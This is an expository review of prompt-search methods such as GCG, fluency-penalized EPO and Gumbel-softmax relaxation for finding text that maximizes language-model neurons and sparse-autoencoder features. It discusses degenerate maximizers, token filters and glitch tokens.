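# Constraints other than fluency that keep prompt search from finding degenerate maximizers of language-model neurons and features

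## How prompt search works and how it goes wrong

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, and interpretability researchers try to work out what particular values respond to. One approach is to run the model over a big sample of ordinary text and collect the passages that push a chosen value highest. In prompt search, researchers instead start from a short text, change it piece by piece, keep the changes that raise the value, and read the result. Researchers have done the equivalent with image models since the 2010s, calling it feature visualization.

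Search can find triggers that are missing from a text sample. It also takes fairly little compute for a handful of targets. Each run in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) took about 200 seconds on one graphics card. But a search that only maximizes a score may return text that explains nothing. It often returns a single repeated word, fragments that hardly occur in real writing, or text whose score depends on a token's position. Rewarding fluent text is the best-known remedy, but it fixes only some of these failures, so researchers have also restricted the tokens, positions, candidates and targets.

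### Tokens, neurons and features

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary: 32,000 of them for Meta's Llama 2 7B, 128,256 for Llama 3 8B. Each token has its own vector of numbers, its embedding, and the model starts by placing the right embedding at each position of the text. A stack of blocks then revises these vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the work of one block as

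$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(H_i))$$

Here $H_i$ holds the vectors that reach block $i$, with one vector per position. "Norm" rescales each vector to a standard length, and $F_i$ is the function the block computes. Every block adds its output to $H_i$, so the vectors form a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention blocks carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while feed-forward blocks process each position separately.

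A neuron is a single unit inside a feed-forward block, and its activation is its output at a given position. Neurons make awkward targets because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that activate neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Even the highest-scoring prompts mixed words for components ("nodal", "subsystem"), list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". The researchers could not say what the neuron was for.

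The usual explanation is that a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features lie along directions that do not line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It takes the residual-stream vector $x$ at one position, encodes it as a much longer list of strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

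$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, rewarding accurate reconstruction with few active entries. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero; *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a version that keeps only a fixed number of the largest ones. *SAEExplainer* (2026) writes out the final sum, where $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ (column $i$ of the decoder matrix) and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present at the current position in the text. Ideally, each $v_i$ represents one concept.

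A prompt search can try to raise a neuron's activation, one $f_i$, or an output score, such as the margin by which the model scores "dog" above other next tokens. Below, $t$ is the prompt and $a(t)$ is the value being raised.

### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A prompt can't be changed by a tiny amount, the way an image can be changed by making one pixel slightly brighter, so prompt search has to swap whole tokens. A 12-token prompt for a model with Llama 3's vocabulary has about 1.5 million neighbours that differ from it in one token, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a gradient to choose which ones to try. According to *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), GCG comes from work on adversarial prompts and builds on two older techniques, HotFlip and AutoPrompt. One step of GCG works as follows.

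1. Write the prompt as a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. Each row has a 1 in the column of its current token and 0 everywhere else. This is the one-hot encoding. Multiplying a row by the matrix of embeddings gives the same vector as looking the token up, but, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, point out, a look-up has no gradient and a multiplication does.
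2. Run the model forward on the prompt, then backward. The backward pass yields a gradient $G$ with an entry for every token at every position, including all the tokens that are not in the prompt.
3. At each position, keep the $k$ tokens with the most favourable gradient. Thompson and colleagues set $k$ to 512.
4. Make copies of the prompt, each with one change: a random position receives a random token from that position's shortlist. Thompson and colleagues made 32 copies of each prompt.
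5. Run the model forward on every copy and record its actual score.
6. Keep the best copy and start again. Their runs lasted 300 rounds.

Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at position $j$ should change the score by roughly $G_{j,v} - G_{j,u}$. The second term is the same for every candidate at that position, so sorting by $G_{j,v}$ is enough to make the shortlist. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes the result as an approximate ranking of swaps. It is rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while a swap replaces one whole vector with another. Cardoso and colleagues later measured the ranking on SAE features and found it noisy. GCG therefore tests its candidates in the fifth step instead of relying on the estimate.

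### High scores that explain nothing

A degenerate optimum is a prompt that scores well, or traps the search, without showing what the target normally responds to. Whether a prompt counts as degenerate depends partly on the question being asked. In *ContextBench*, a benchmark for this kind of search, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) separate informative shortcuts from uninformative artefacts. If an SAE feature fires on a spelling and not on a meaning, a prompt that exploits the spelling reveals something true about the feature. They told shortcuts from artefacts by reading the outputs, and doing so from the score alone is probably not possible.

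The simplest failure is copying the target word into the prompt, which happens when the target is an output score. A model that has just read "dog" several times is more likely to predict "dog" again. Thompson and colleagues found that the search often just repeated the target token, until they rejected every prompt containing the letters of the target word. Graham and colleagues found the same problem in a task where the search rewrites one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word at the end. In 8 of the 20 stories they inspected by hand, GCG had inserted the target word itself. Less direct shortcuts were rare. In one story, the model was supposed to predict that experts would find a politician's healthcare plan "rash", but the search inserted "shingles" into the sentence, which steered the model toward the skin condition.

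Repetition can also come from the way a search builds its prompts. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical feature that fires only on the token "foo". If the search scores the last position and adds tokens on the right, each new token becomes the scored position, so the best choice is always "foo" and the prompt becomes "foo foo foo". A reader can learn from this prompt which token activates the feature, but not which context before the token would have raised the activation further.

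Some maximizers consist largely of tokens that the model seldom saw in training. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to build prompts that reproduce the effect of an ordinary sentence, and compared the tokens with the training data of two models. The optimized prompts relied more on rare tokens, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means that every token occurs equally often, the prompts for Pythia-1.4B reached 0.93, against 0.80 for the original sentences. Melamed and colleagues suggest that poorly trained tokens send a stronger signal through the gradient, but they did not test this. Their target was also the model's output, so extending their findings to neurons and features is an inference. When they removed tokens one at a time, most removals made little difference. A person reading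 such a prompt therefore sees rare tokens mixed with filler and can't tell from the text which few tokens produce the effect.

At the first position of the input, almost any token can score high on some targets. Sun and colleagues placed vocabulary items there in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations, which are values in a few channels of the residual stream that often exceed the normal range by several orders of magnitude. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map in every prompt. This map pushes the vector toward a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously, and the residual stream carries the result through most of the network. Sun and colleagues were not searching for prompts, but a target that overlaps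 with those channels would score high with almost any token in first position, so the winning token would be uninformative. Full stops and line breaks can cause similar spikes elsewhere in a text.

Prompt search can also combine several triggers in one prompt. Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Thompson and colleagues' search combined them into strings that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie for example" and "example f.ie.". They regard these strings as useful evidence that the neuron detects several phrases at once, which seems right here because the phrases are related. If the triggers were unrelated, the same process would produce a mixture with no single clear meaning. The strongest prompts can also mislead because they don't reveal that, below an activation of about 5, this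 neuron responds to many prompts that have nothing to do with examples.

### Runs that stall at a low score

Thompson and colleagues ran their search on the same neuron 60 times, starting from different random prompts. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. A researcher who saw only the run that reached 2.4 could easily have settled on the wrong explanation, because the neuron responds to many different things at that level.

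Prompt search goes wrong partly because it swaps one token at a time. When an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone usually produces nonsense, so the search never reaches the pair. Graham and colleagues make the same point about coordinated changes in general. Very narrow features are also difficult. Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for the one token that activates a feature, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, to looking for a needle in a haystack. They add that the directions of SAE features are not at right angles to each other, so features interfere, especially at low activations. A small rise in the score may then come from a neighbouring feature and lead the search away from the right token.

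Stalled runs need a different fix from runs that produce high-scoring prompts that explain nothing. In the high-scoring case, more rounds will mostly produce similar prompts, so the rules have to change. A stalled run may already have good rules. It needs other starting points, larger moves or more varied candidates, and a new restriction can even block the path the search would have taken. The activation ratio can roughly distinguish the two cases. It is the prompt's activation divided by the dataset maximum, which is the highest activation of the same target in a large sample of ordinary text. A ratio far below 1 suggests a stalled run. A ratio above 1 rules out a stalled run but doesn't show whether the prompt is informative.

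### What a fluency penalty leaves undone

The standard way to keep the text readable is to subtract a penalty for surprising text from the score:

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

$n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability a language model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. The average of $-\log p$ over the prompt is its cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search trades for lower cross-entropy. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain GCG. Thompson and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps a population of prompts, each with a different $\lambda$. For comparison, 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1.

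After a few copies of a word, the model expects another, so the fluency penalty can favour repetitive prompts that it should remove. Graham and colleagues noticed that very low cross-entropy often signals repeated words, and they accept only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Prompts that copy the target word can also survive the penalty. In their sample of 20 stories, EPO, which uses a penalty, inserted the word 8 times, as often as GCG, which does not. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the penalty helped. A prompt with many triggers can also be fluent. One EPO prompt for the "example" neuron ends in "(ie example, if" and has a cross-entropy of 3.81, almost the average for real text.

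The search can keep a single odd token because the penalty is an average over the prompt's tokens. Suppose the surprise of one token in a 12-token prompt rises from 3.7 to 12. The cross-entropy then rises by about 0.7, ignoring any effect on later tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the search will keep the odd token whenever it adds more than 0.7 to the activation.

The penalty may harm stalled runs. It discourages half-finished changes to a two-token word, because the intermediate text is less fluent than the text before or after the change. Some researchers had hoped that a preference for natural text would instead guide the search out of gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 SAE features, chosen with a bias toward difficult ones, with $\lambda$ at 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Stronger penalties kept activations lower across the whole set.

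### Where other constraints can act

Every constraint other than fluency changes which tokens the search may use, which positions count, which candidates it keeps after each round, or the target and its scale.

A token filter bars some tokens from the search. It can delete their columns from the gradient table before GCG picks its shortlist, so that they never appear in a candidate, or it can check finished candidates and throw some out. To prevent copying, Graham and colleagues recommend the second kind, discarding any candidate that contains the target word or one of a few banned tokens. Checking the finished text also catches a target word that the search has assembled from two permitted tokens. Filters are suited to blocking copied words and rare tokens, but they risk excluding the true maximizer of a feature that really does respond to a rare token.

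The scored positions matter because a model computes an activation at every position, and $a(t)$ could refer to any of them. Cardoso and colleagues use the last position. Graham and colleagues mostly use the highest value anywhere in the prompt, having found that the mean over all positions worked worse. Using the highest value includes the first position, with the spikes that Sun and colleagues describe. A position mask can exclude that position from the score, or hold the opening tokens fixed so that the search edits only later ones.

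At the end of each step, plain GCG keeps only the best candidate. A search can change this selection rule by keeping several dissimilar prompts, restarting occasionally, or penalizing repetitive candidates. This variety is the natural remedy for stalling because it gives the search more than one route. It may also help the search find separate prompts for several meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

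The last possibility is to change the target itself. An SAE feature that represents one concept has fewer unrelated triggers for a prompt to combine than a polysemantic neuron does. The target's scale also matters, because $\lambda$ weighs cross-entropy against raw activation. With $\lambda = 1$, one extra unit of cross-entropy offsets one unit of activation, which is a fifth of the range of a neuron that peaks at 5 but only a hundredth of the range of a feature that peaks at 100. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit only targets on about the same scale as the cross-entropy. If each target's activation were divided by its dataset maximum before the penalty is applied, the same $\lambda$ would subtract the same fraction of that maximum from every target per unit of cross-entropy.

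## 2017–2018: diversity terms for images and the first optimized texts

The idea of searching for several different maximizers at once predates GCG. It comes from work on image models, where *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gave it a simple form. In 2018, researchers tried to optimize text for single neurons by blending words instead of swapping them. That method has since fallen out of use, and none of the four prompt search methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared blends words.

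### Images that have to differ

An image search usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels along the gradient until a chosen unit responds strongly. It returns one image, which may show only one of the things the unit responds to. Earlier researchers had looked for variety in the dataset, for example by starting the search from several dissimilar photographs. Olah and colleagues instead optimized a batch of images together, with a penalty for similarity between them.

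They measured resemblance with a tool from artistic style transfer. Each channel in a layer $n$ of the network produces a map of responses across the image. The Gram matrix $G$ of an image records how strongly each pair of channels, $i$ and $j$, responds in the same places:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

The sum runs over all positions $(x,y)$, so the matrix captures which patterns occur together but not where they are. Moving the same texture to another part of the image would hardly count as a difference. The diversity term turns each matrix into one long vector and compares every pair of images, $a$ and $b$:

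$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The search maximizes this term together with the activations.

For one unit of the image classifier GoogLeNet, ordinary optimization produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The diverse batch included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. For a unit in a higher layer, the batch showed several kinds of ball. Optimizing for another unit produced cats, foxes and car bodies,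 and Olah and colleagues took such mixtures as a sign that neurons may be the wrong things to study.

Polysemantic units are still a problem in image work. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a search on one channel of an image generator returned a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The channel's activation peaked at 14.3, above its normal range of 3 to 5, so the search had not stalled.

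Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity term can add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. It can also separate images in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, a reader might want footballs in one image and golf balls in another, but the term does not sort images by type of ball.

Adding up similarities over all pairs has another weakness. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, point out that a batch can have a high average distance without being diverse, for example when half the images are copies of one picture and the other half are copies of a very different one. They therefore rewarded the smallest distance between any two images, which is zero if the batch contains a duplicate. They chose the largest diversity weight that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.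 In one layer of the classifier VGG-19, this increased the smallest distance at least twofold for every unit, and up to a hundredfold, which shows that a single best image misses much of what those units respond to.

It is less clear that people learn much from these images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants which of two photographs would strongly activate a group of units. Participants first saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, including a diversity term. They chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 92% when the examples were photographs and 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, accuracy with synthetic images rose from about 65% for a single image to 72% for the full set.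 The full set added weakly activating images as well as additional strongly activating ones, and there was no comparison without the diversity term, so the gain can't be attributed to diversity. In a different task, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found 67% accuracy with synthetic images and 60% with no examples.

### Blending words into a prompt

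In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) wanted to avoid the limits of searching a corpus of existing text. A neuron may appear to need grammatical sentences only because the corpus contains no other kind. It may also respond to two subjects that seldom occur in the same passage, so the search may find few or no examples containing both.

The most direct approach is to adjust word embeddings by gradient ascent, as one would pixels, and then replace each resulting vector with the nearest real word. Poerner and colleagues found that these vectors were not close to any word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one. The search had therefore maximized the activation for vectors that were not in the final text.

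They instead optimized a choice of words using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) had developed in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for training networks that make discrete choices. The relaxation lets the search use mixtures of words at first and requires it to settle on single words later.

1. Give each position $t$ in the prompt a row of adjustable numbers $x_t$, one for each word in the vocabulary.
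2. Apply the softmax function to each row, which turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Call these weights $p_t$. Without this step, the numbers can become very large or negative, unlike anything the model received in training.
3. Take the logarithm of each weight and add random noise $g = -\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.
4. Divide the results by a temperature $\tau$ and apply softmax again:

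$$p_t^{\text{gbl}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log p_t + g_t}{\tau}\right]$$

5. Average the word embeddings using these new weights, run the model on the averages, and move the numbers in $x_t$ in the direction that raises the activation.
6. Repeat while lowering $\tau$. At the end, keep the highest-scoring word at each position.

Because of the noise, the highest-scoring word is a random draw from the weights $p_t$, so the search keeps trying other words in proportion to their weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the words mix. If two words have noisy scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring word gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other at $\tau = 1$ and about 22,000 times at $\tau = 0.1$. Starting at a low temperature would make the input look like real text immediately, but Jang and colleagues warn that the gradients then vary a lot from one draw to the next.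 They therefore start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero.

### What the first optimized texts looked like

Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a small model already analysed in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016). Its two recurrent networks read a sentence word by word and share word embeddings. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the sentence describes. Poerner and colleagues trained their version on 566,435 image captions.

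They then picked 160 neurons at random from the projection layers, the last layers of the two networks. In the language network, each of these neurons outputs the score of one possible next word. The researchers compared corpus search with optimization on embeddings, on unrestricted word weights, on softmax weights, and with the full Gumbel-softmax method. Only the full Gumbel-softmax method reached higher activations than corpus search. The difference was significant in both networks ($p < 0.001$) and also held for groups of neurons in the hidden layers.

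These are some of the five-word strings they found, with activations in brackets:

| Target | Best from corpus search | Best from Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Visual neuron 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| Visual neuron 657 | fighter jet flying in formation (31.25) | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight (37.82) |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
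| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |

The misspellings come from Imaginet's dictionary. In the seven examples that Poerner and colleagues print, the activation ratio ranges from about 1.16 to 1.43, with the best string from the corpus used as the dataset maximum.

Much of this text is informative even though none of it is fluent. The strings for the visual network are mostly lists of nouns, with few words like "a" or "and". Corpus search can't show that such words are unnecessary, because captions are full of them. Kádár and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by deleting words from sentences. Deleting nouns affected the visual network most, and deleting grammatical words affected it little. The language network's optimized string for "umbrella" has "under an" directly before the predicted word, which suggests that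 this network uses some grammar.

Other words are harder to explain. "Fangs" doesn't obviously belong with the food words, or "phrases" with the aircraft words. The "race" string combines horses and motorcycles, while the corpus example has only a horse. The string reveals a second trigger but puts both triggers into one prompt, whereas a diversity term for images is meant to spread them over several images. Poerner and colleagues had no such term, and later work on text got variety from separate search groups instead.

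Their evaluation also relied on the assumption that a higher activation means a better representation of the neuron, which degenerate optima undermine. They did not test whether readers could use the strings to predict what the neuron does. The examples are encouraging, but the statistics show only that the search found higher scores.

### Why the method struggled on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same relaxation on BERT, a much more complex language model that Google published in 2018. They started the search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. Many other runs never got back to the activation of their starting sentence.

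Thompson and colleagues later cited this work, which they dated 2018, for the point that a search can lose activation when it projects an optimized embedding onto the nearest token. Bäuerle and Wexler saw a similar gap early in a run, when the blend of tokens scored well but the text made of the top-ranked tokens scored much lower. Their method lowered the temperature to close the gap gradually, rather than projecting free embeddings onto tokens at the end. The gap closed even in runs that ended with a poor prompt.

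To find out what went wrong, they let the search change only one word and checked every vocabulary item at that position. The best choice for one neuron was "hands". The search had given "hands" a very low weight while it was still blending tokens, and could not recover the word as the temperature fell. The remaining candidates were three word fragments, "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. A token that works well alone can contribute little to a mixture, and lowering the temperature then removes it permanently.

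They also suspected that some neurons respond to one token but not to its neighbours in embedding space, so the gradient gives little guidance toward that token. For a neuron that responded strongly to "for", the closest tokens produced much weaker activations, and none was among the thirty tokens that activated the neuron most.

The relaxation did work fairly well on BERT when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, especially an early one. A whole layer supplies many values to match, which probably guides the search much better than one neuron does.

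### Real tokens are a weak constraint

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues later measured how much activation a search loses when it has to use real words. They optimized a single input vector for each of 924 BERT neurons, without requiring it to resemble a word. The mean activation was 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best word in the vocabulary. Replacing each vector with the nearest word would not have helped, because that word was the neuron's best word in only 0.3% of cases.

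Baeumel and colleagues call Poerner and colleagues' restriction to real words the strongest possible constraint, and argue that explanations in words miss most of what a neuron can do. They also concede that their own vectors may be adversarial inputs from a part of the space that contains no words. The adversarial reading seems better for anyone who wants to know how a neuron behaves in use, since BERT normally receives embeddings of real tokens. The restriction to real words strongly limits the score and removes a huge number of irrelevant maximizers.

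It is much weaker as a way to get readable text. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, show this with networks that classify product reviews using filters that read two to four words at a time. A filter's score is the sum of separate scores for each word slot, so choosing the highest-scoring word for every slot gives the exact maximum over all combinations of real words. For one filter, that maximum is "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0. The highest-scoring phrase in actual reviews is "still working perfect", at 6.42. Averaged over all filters in the model, the best natural phrases scored 30% below the best possible ones.

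Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the extra score means so little because a word such as "crt" can score highly in the first slot without affecting the classifier. It rarely appears there alongside other high-scoring words, so its score is more or less random, but an unrestricted search still picks it. To find out what a filter detects, they used phrases from real reviews, dropped the low-scoring ones, and grouped the rest by which slots contributed most. One filter's phrases split into those like "was super intriguing" and those beginning "go wrong", which reviewers mostly use in "can't go wrong".

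GCG avoids the trouble with blends, but it can still return any of the token combinations that nobody would write.

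## 2020–2023: limiting which tokens the search may use

The most direct way to keep unwanted text out of a maximizer is to forbid some tokens. Researchers have barred tokens because they gave the answer away, were not English words, rarely appeared in the model's training data, or could not come from ordinary text. The main experiments from 2020 to 2023 all searched for prompts that change a model's output, such as its next word or the image it generates, so any conclusions about neurons and SAE features are inferences from that work.

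### How a filter enters the search

In GCG, a token filter acts just before the search draws its shortlist. Call the set of barred tokens $B$. After the backward pass, the search overwrites their entries in the gradient table:

$$G_{j,v} = -\infty \quad \text{for every position } j \text{ and every token } v \in B$$

The search sets the gradient entries for barred tokens to $-\infty$, then picks the $k$ tokens with the highest entries at each position, so every place on the shortlist goes to a permitted token. (A search that minimizes a loss uses $+\infty$ instead.) If the search removed barred tokens after drawing the shortlist, it could have very few candidates left, because the barred tokens may be the ones with the highest gradient entries.

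The set $B$ stays the same throughout a run, so the filter takes almost no computing time. The starting prompt must also contain no barred tokens. Otherwise, one can remain for the whole run if no swap at its position improves the score.

A token filter can't raise the highest possible score, since every prompt it permits was also available without it. It can help a search get closer to that score by keeping it away from dead ends. But researchers mostly use filters to get more informative prompts, and comparing scores doesn't show how informative a prompt is.

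### Tokens and sequences that ordinary text never produces

The search loses little by excluding special tokens, which are markers that developers add to the vocabulary by hand, for example to show where an input begins. A maximizer full of them shows how the model handles input formats but little about language. Many models also have special tokens that never occurred in training, which developers reserve for later fine-tuning (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*).

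Other tokens hold only part of a character. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte for each ASCII character (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) and two to four bytes for every other character. A token that contains only one byte of a three-byte character doesn't display as anything readable.

A third group consists of tokens that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, never outputs. Land and Bartolo find them by converting each token to text, tokenizing the text again and checking whether the same token comes back. Llama 2, for instance, has a token for every possible byte, but ordinary letters also have their own tokens, so the tokenizer never outputs the byte versions of those letters. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) removes all three groups before searching a vocabulary. During the test, it puts a fixed symbol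 in front of each token so that the tokenizer treats the token as the continuation of a text.

Two tokens can each pass this test alone but fail it together. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) list two fragments of a username in GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" (token 42089) and " TheNitromeFan" (token 42090). Suppose a search puts " TheNitrome" directly before the token "Fan".

1. The search runs the model on these two tokens and records an activation.
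2. Converting the tokens to text gives " TheNitromeFan".
3. The tokenizer merges neighbouring pieces whenever it has learned a merge for them, so it turns this text into the single token 42090.
4. The new sequence differs from the one the search scored, and a retokenization check rejects the candidate.

Without the check, the search would report an activation that nobody could reproduce by typing the text. Two tokens would merge into one with a different embedding, and every later token would move one place to the left. The gradient table can't account for this check, because whether two tokens merge depends on which tokens are next to each other. GCG programs therefore apply it to finished candidates. Each rejection leaves one fewer candidate to test in that round, so a search with strict checks may need to generate more.

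### Glitch tokens

The username fragments also belong to a group of odd tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins came across in early 2023 while building a prompt search for interpretability, which looked for inputs that make GPT-2 produce a chosen word. To see whether tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings, they sorted the vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". Many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

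They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand tokens the GPT-3 model got wrong. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 of these caused only mild confusion, often because they were word parts that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. Researchers now call such tokens glitch tokens.

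According to Land and Bartolo, the problem arises because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. If a username is common in the first and missing from the second, it gets a token that the model never learns to use. The tokenizer also builds long tokens by merging shorter ones and keeps the intermediate pieces, which is how " TheNitrome" became a token.

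Their detection method reads the embeddings directly. In models with separate input and output embeddings, training never strengthens the input embedding of an absent token, and a common training rule called weight decay shrinks it toward zero. A very short input embedding is therefore a warning sign. Other models use the same embeddings for input and output. Every training step lowers the score of the tokens that did not come next, so tokens that never come next all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result $u$, and measure how far each token's embedding $E_t$ points away from it:

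$$d(t) = 1 - \frac{E_t \cdot u}{\lVert E_t \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

A small $d(t)$ suggests an under-trained token. They take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, prompt the model to repeat each token, and count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1%. On the open model OLMo, where they could test the whole vocabulary, testing only the top 2% found 175 of the 191 tokens that fail the repetition test.

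| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

GPT-2 and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but GPT-J has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among them only for GPT-J. A glitch-token filter therefore needs a separate list for each model. These lists usually contain only 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, so barring them restricts the search very little. Newer models still have glitch tokens, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) tries to repair them in finished models by locally changing how the tokenizer splits text.

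*GlitchProber* (2024) provides the most relevant evidence for internal targets. It found abnormal patterns in both the attention and the feed-forward blocks when models read glitch tokens, so a neuron could reach an unusual activation on such a token for reasons unrelated to its normal role. Nobody in this line of work counted how often glitch tokens appear in maximizers of neurons, but there is reason to expect fewer than their reputation suggests. The entry $G_{j,v}$ is the dot product of token $v$'s embedding with the gradient at position $j$, so it is close to zero when the embedding is close to zero and about average when the embedding is close to the average embedding. In both cases, GCG would seldom shortlist the token, even if it would have a large effect when tried.

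Wu and colleagues used gradients to find glitch tokens, by searching for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next. On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens their method proposed were glitch tokens. But glitch tokens tend to be close together, so finding one leads to others when the search considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token at each step, as theirs does. GCG instead ranks the whole vocabulary. The rare tokens that Melamed and colleagues saw in GCG's prompts may mostly be tokens the model learned badly rather than ones it never learned.

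### Barring the answer and its relatives

A filter against copying sometimes has to block many more words than the target. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) tested which facts the language models BERT and RoBERTa had learned in training. For each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, they searched for one sequence of five or seven tokens to put between every subject and a blank. If many people in the examples were born in Paris, putting "Paris" in the prompt would have raised the score without showing that the model knew anything about them.

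Shin and colleagues called this cheating and barred all proper nouns and every token that was a correct answer in the examples used for the search. With the resulting seven-token prompts, BERT's first guess was right for 43.3% of the test facts, compared with 31.1% for prompts written by people and 34.1% for the best earlier single-prompt method. They reported no run without the filter, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

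The prompts were not grammatical, but some were informative. For the position that an athlete plays, the search returned "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is mostly about sport. One of the less clear prompts, found with RoBERTa for musical instruments, contained "Trump", which Shin and colleagues list as an irrelevant word. It may equally be the start of "trumpet", and a filter that compares whole tokens with a list of answers would not remove it. Thompson and colleagues' later ban works on letters, which prevents such fragments for a single target word.

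Even if the search is barred from using any of the answers, it can still find prompts that favour an answer without containing it. Shin and colleagues noticed that their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely, and they suggested rebalancing the examples to reduce this.

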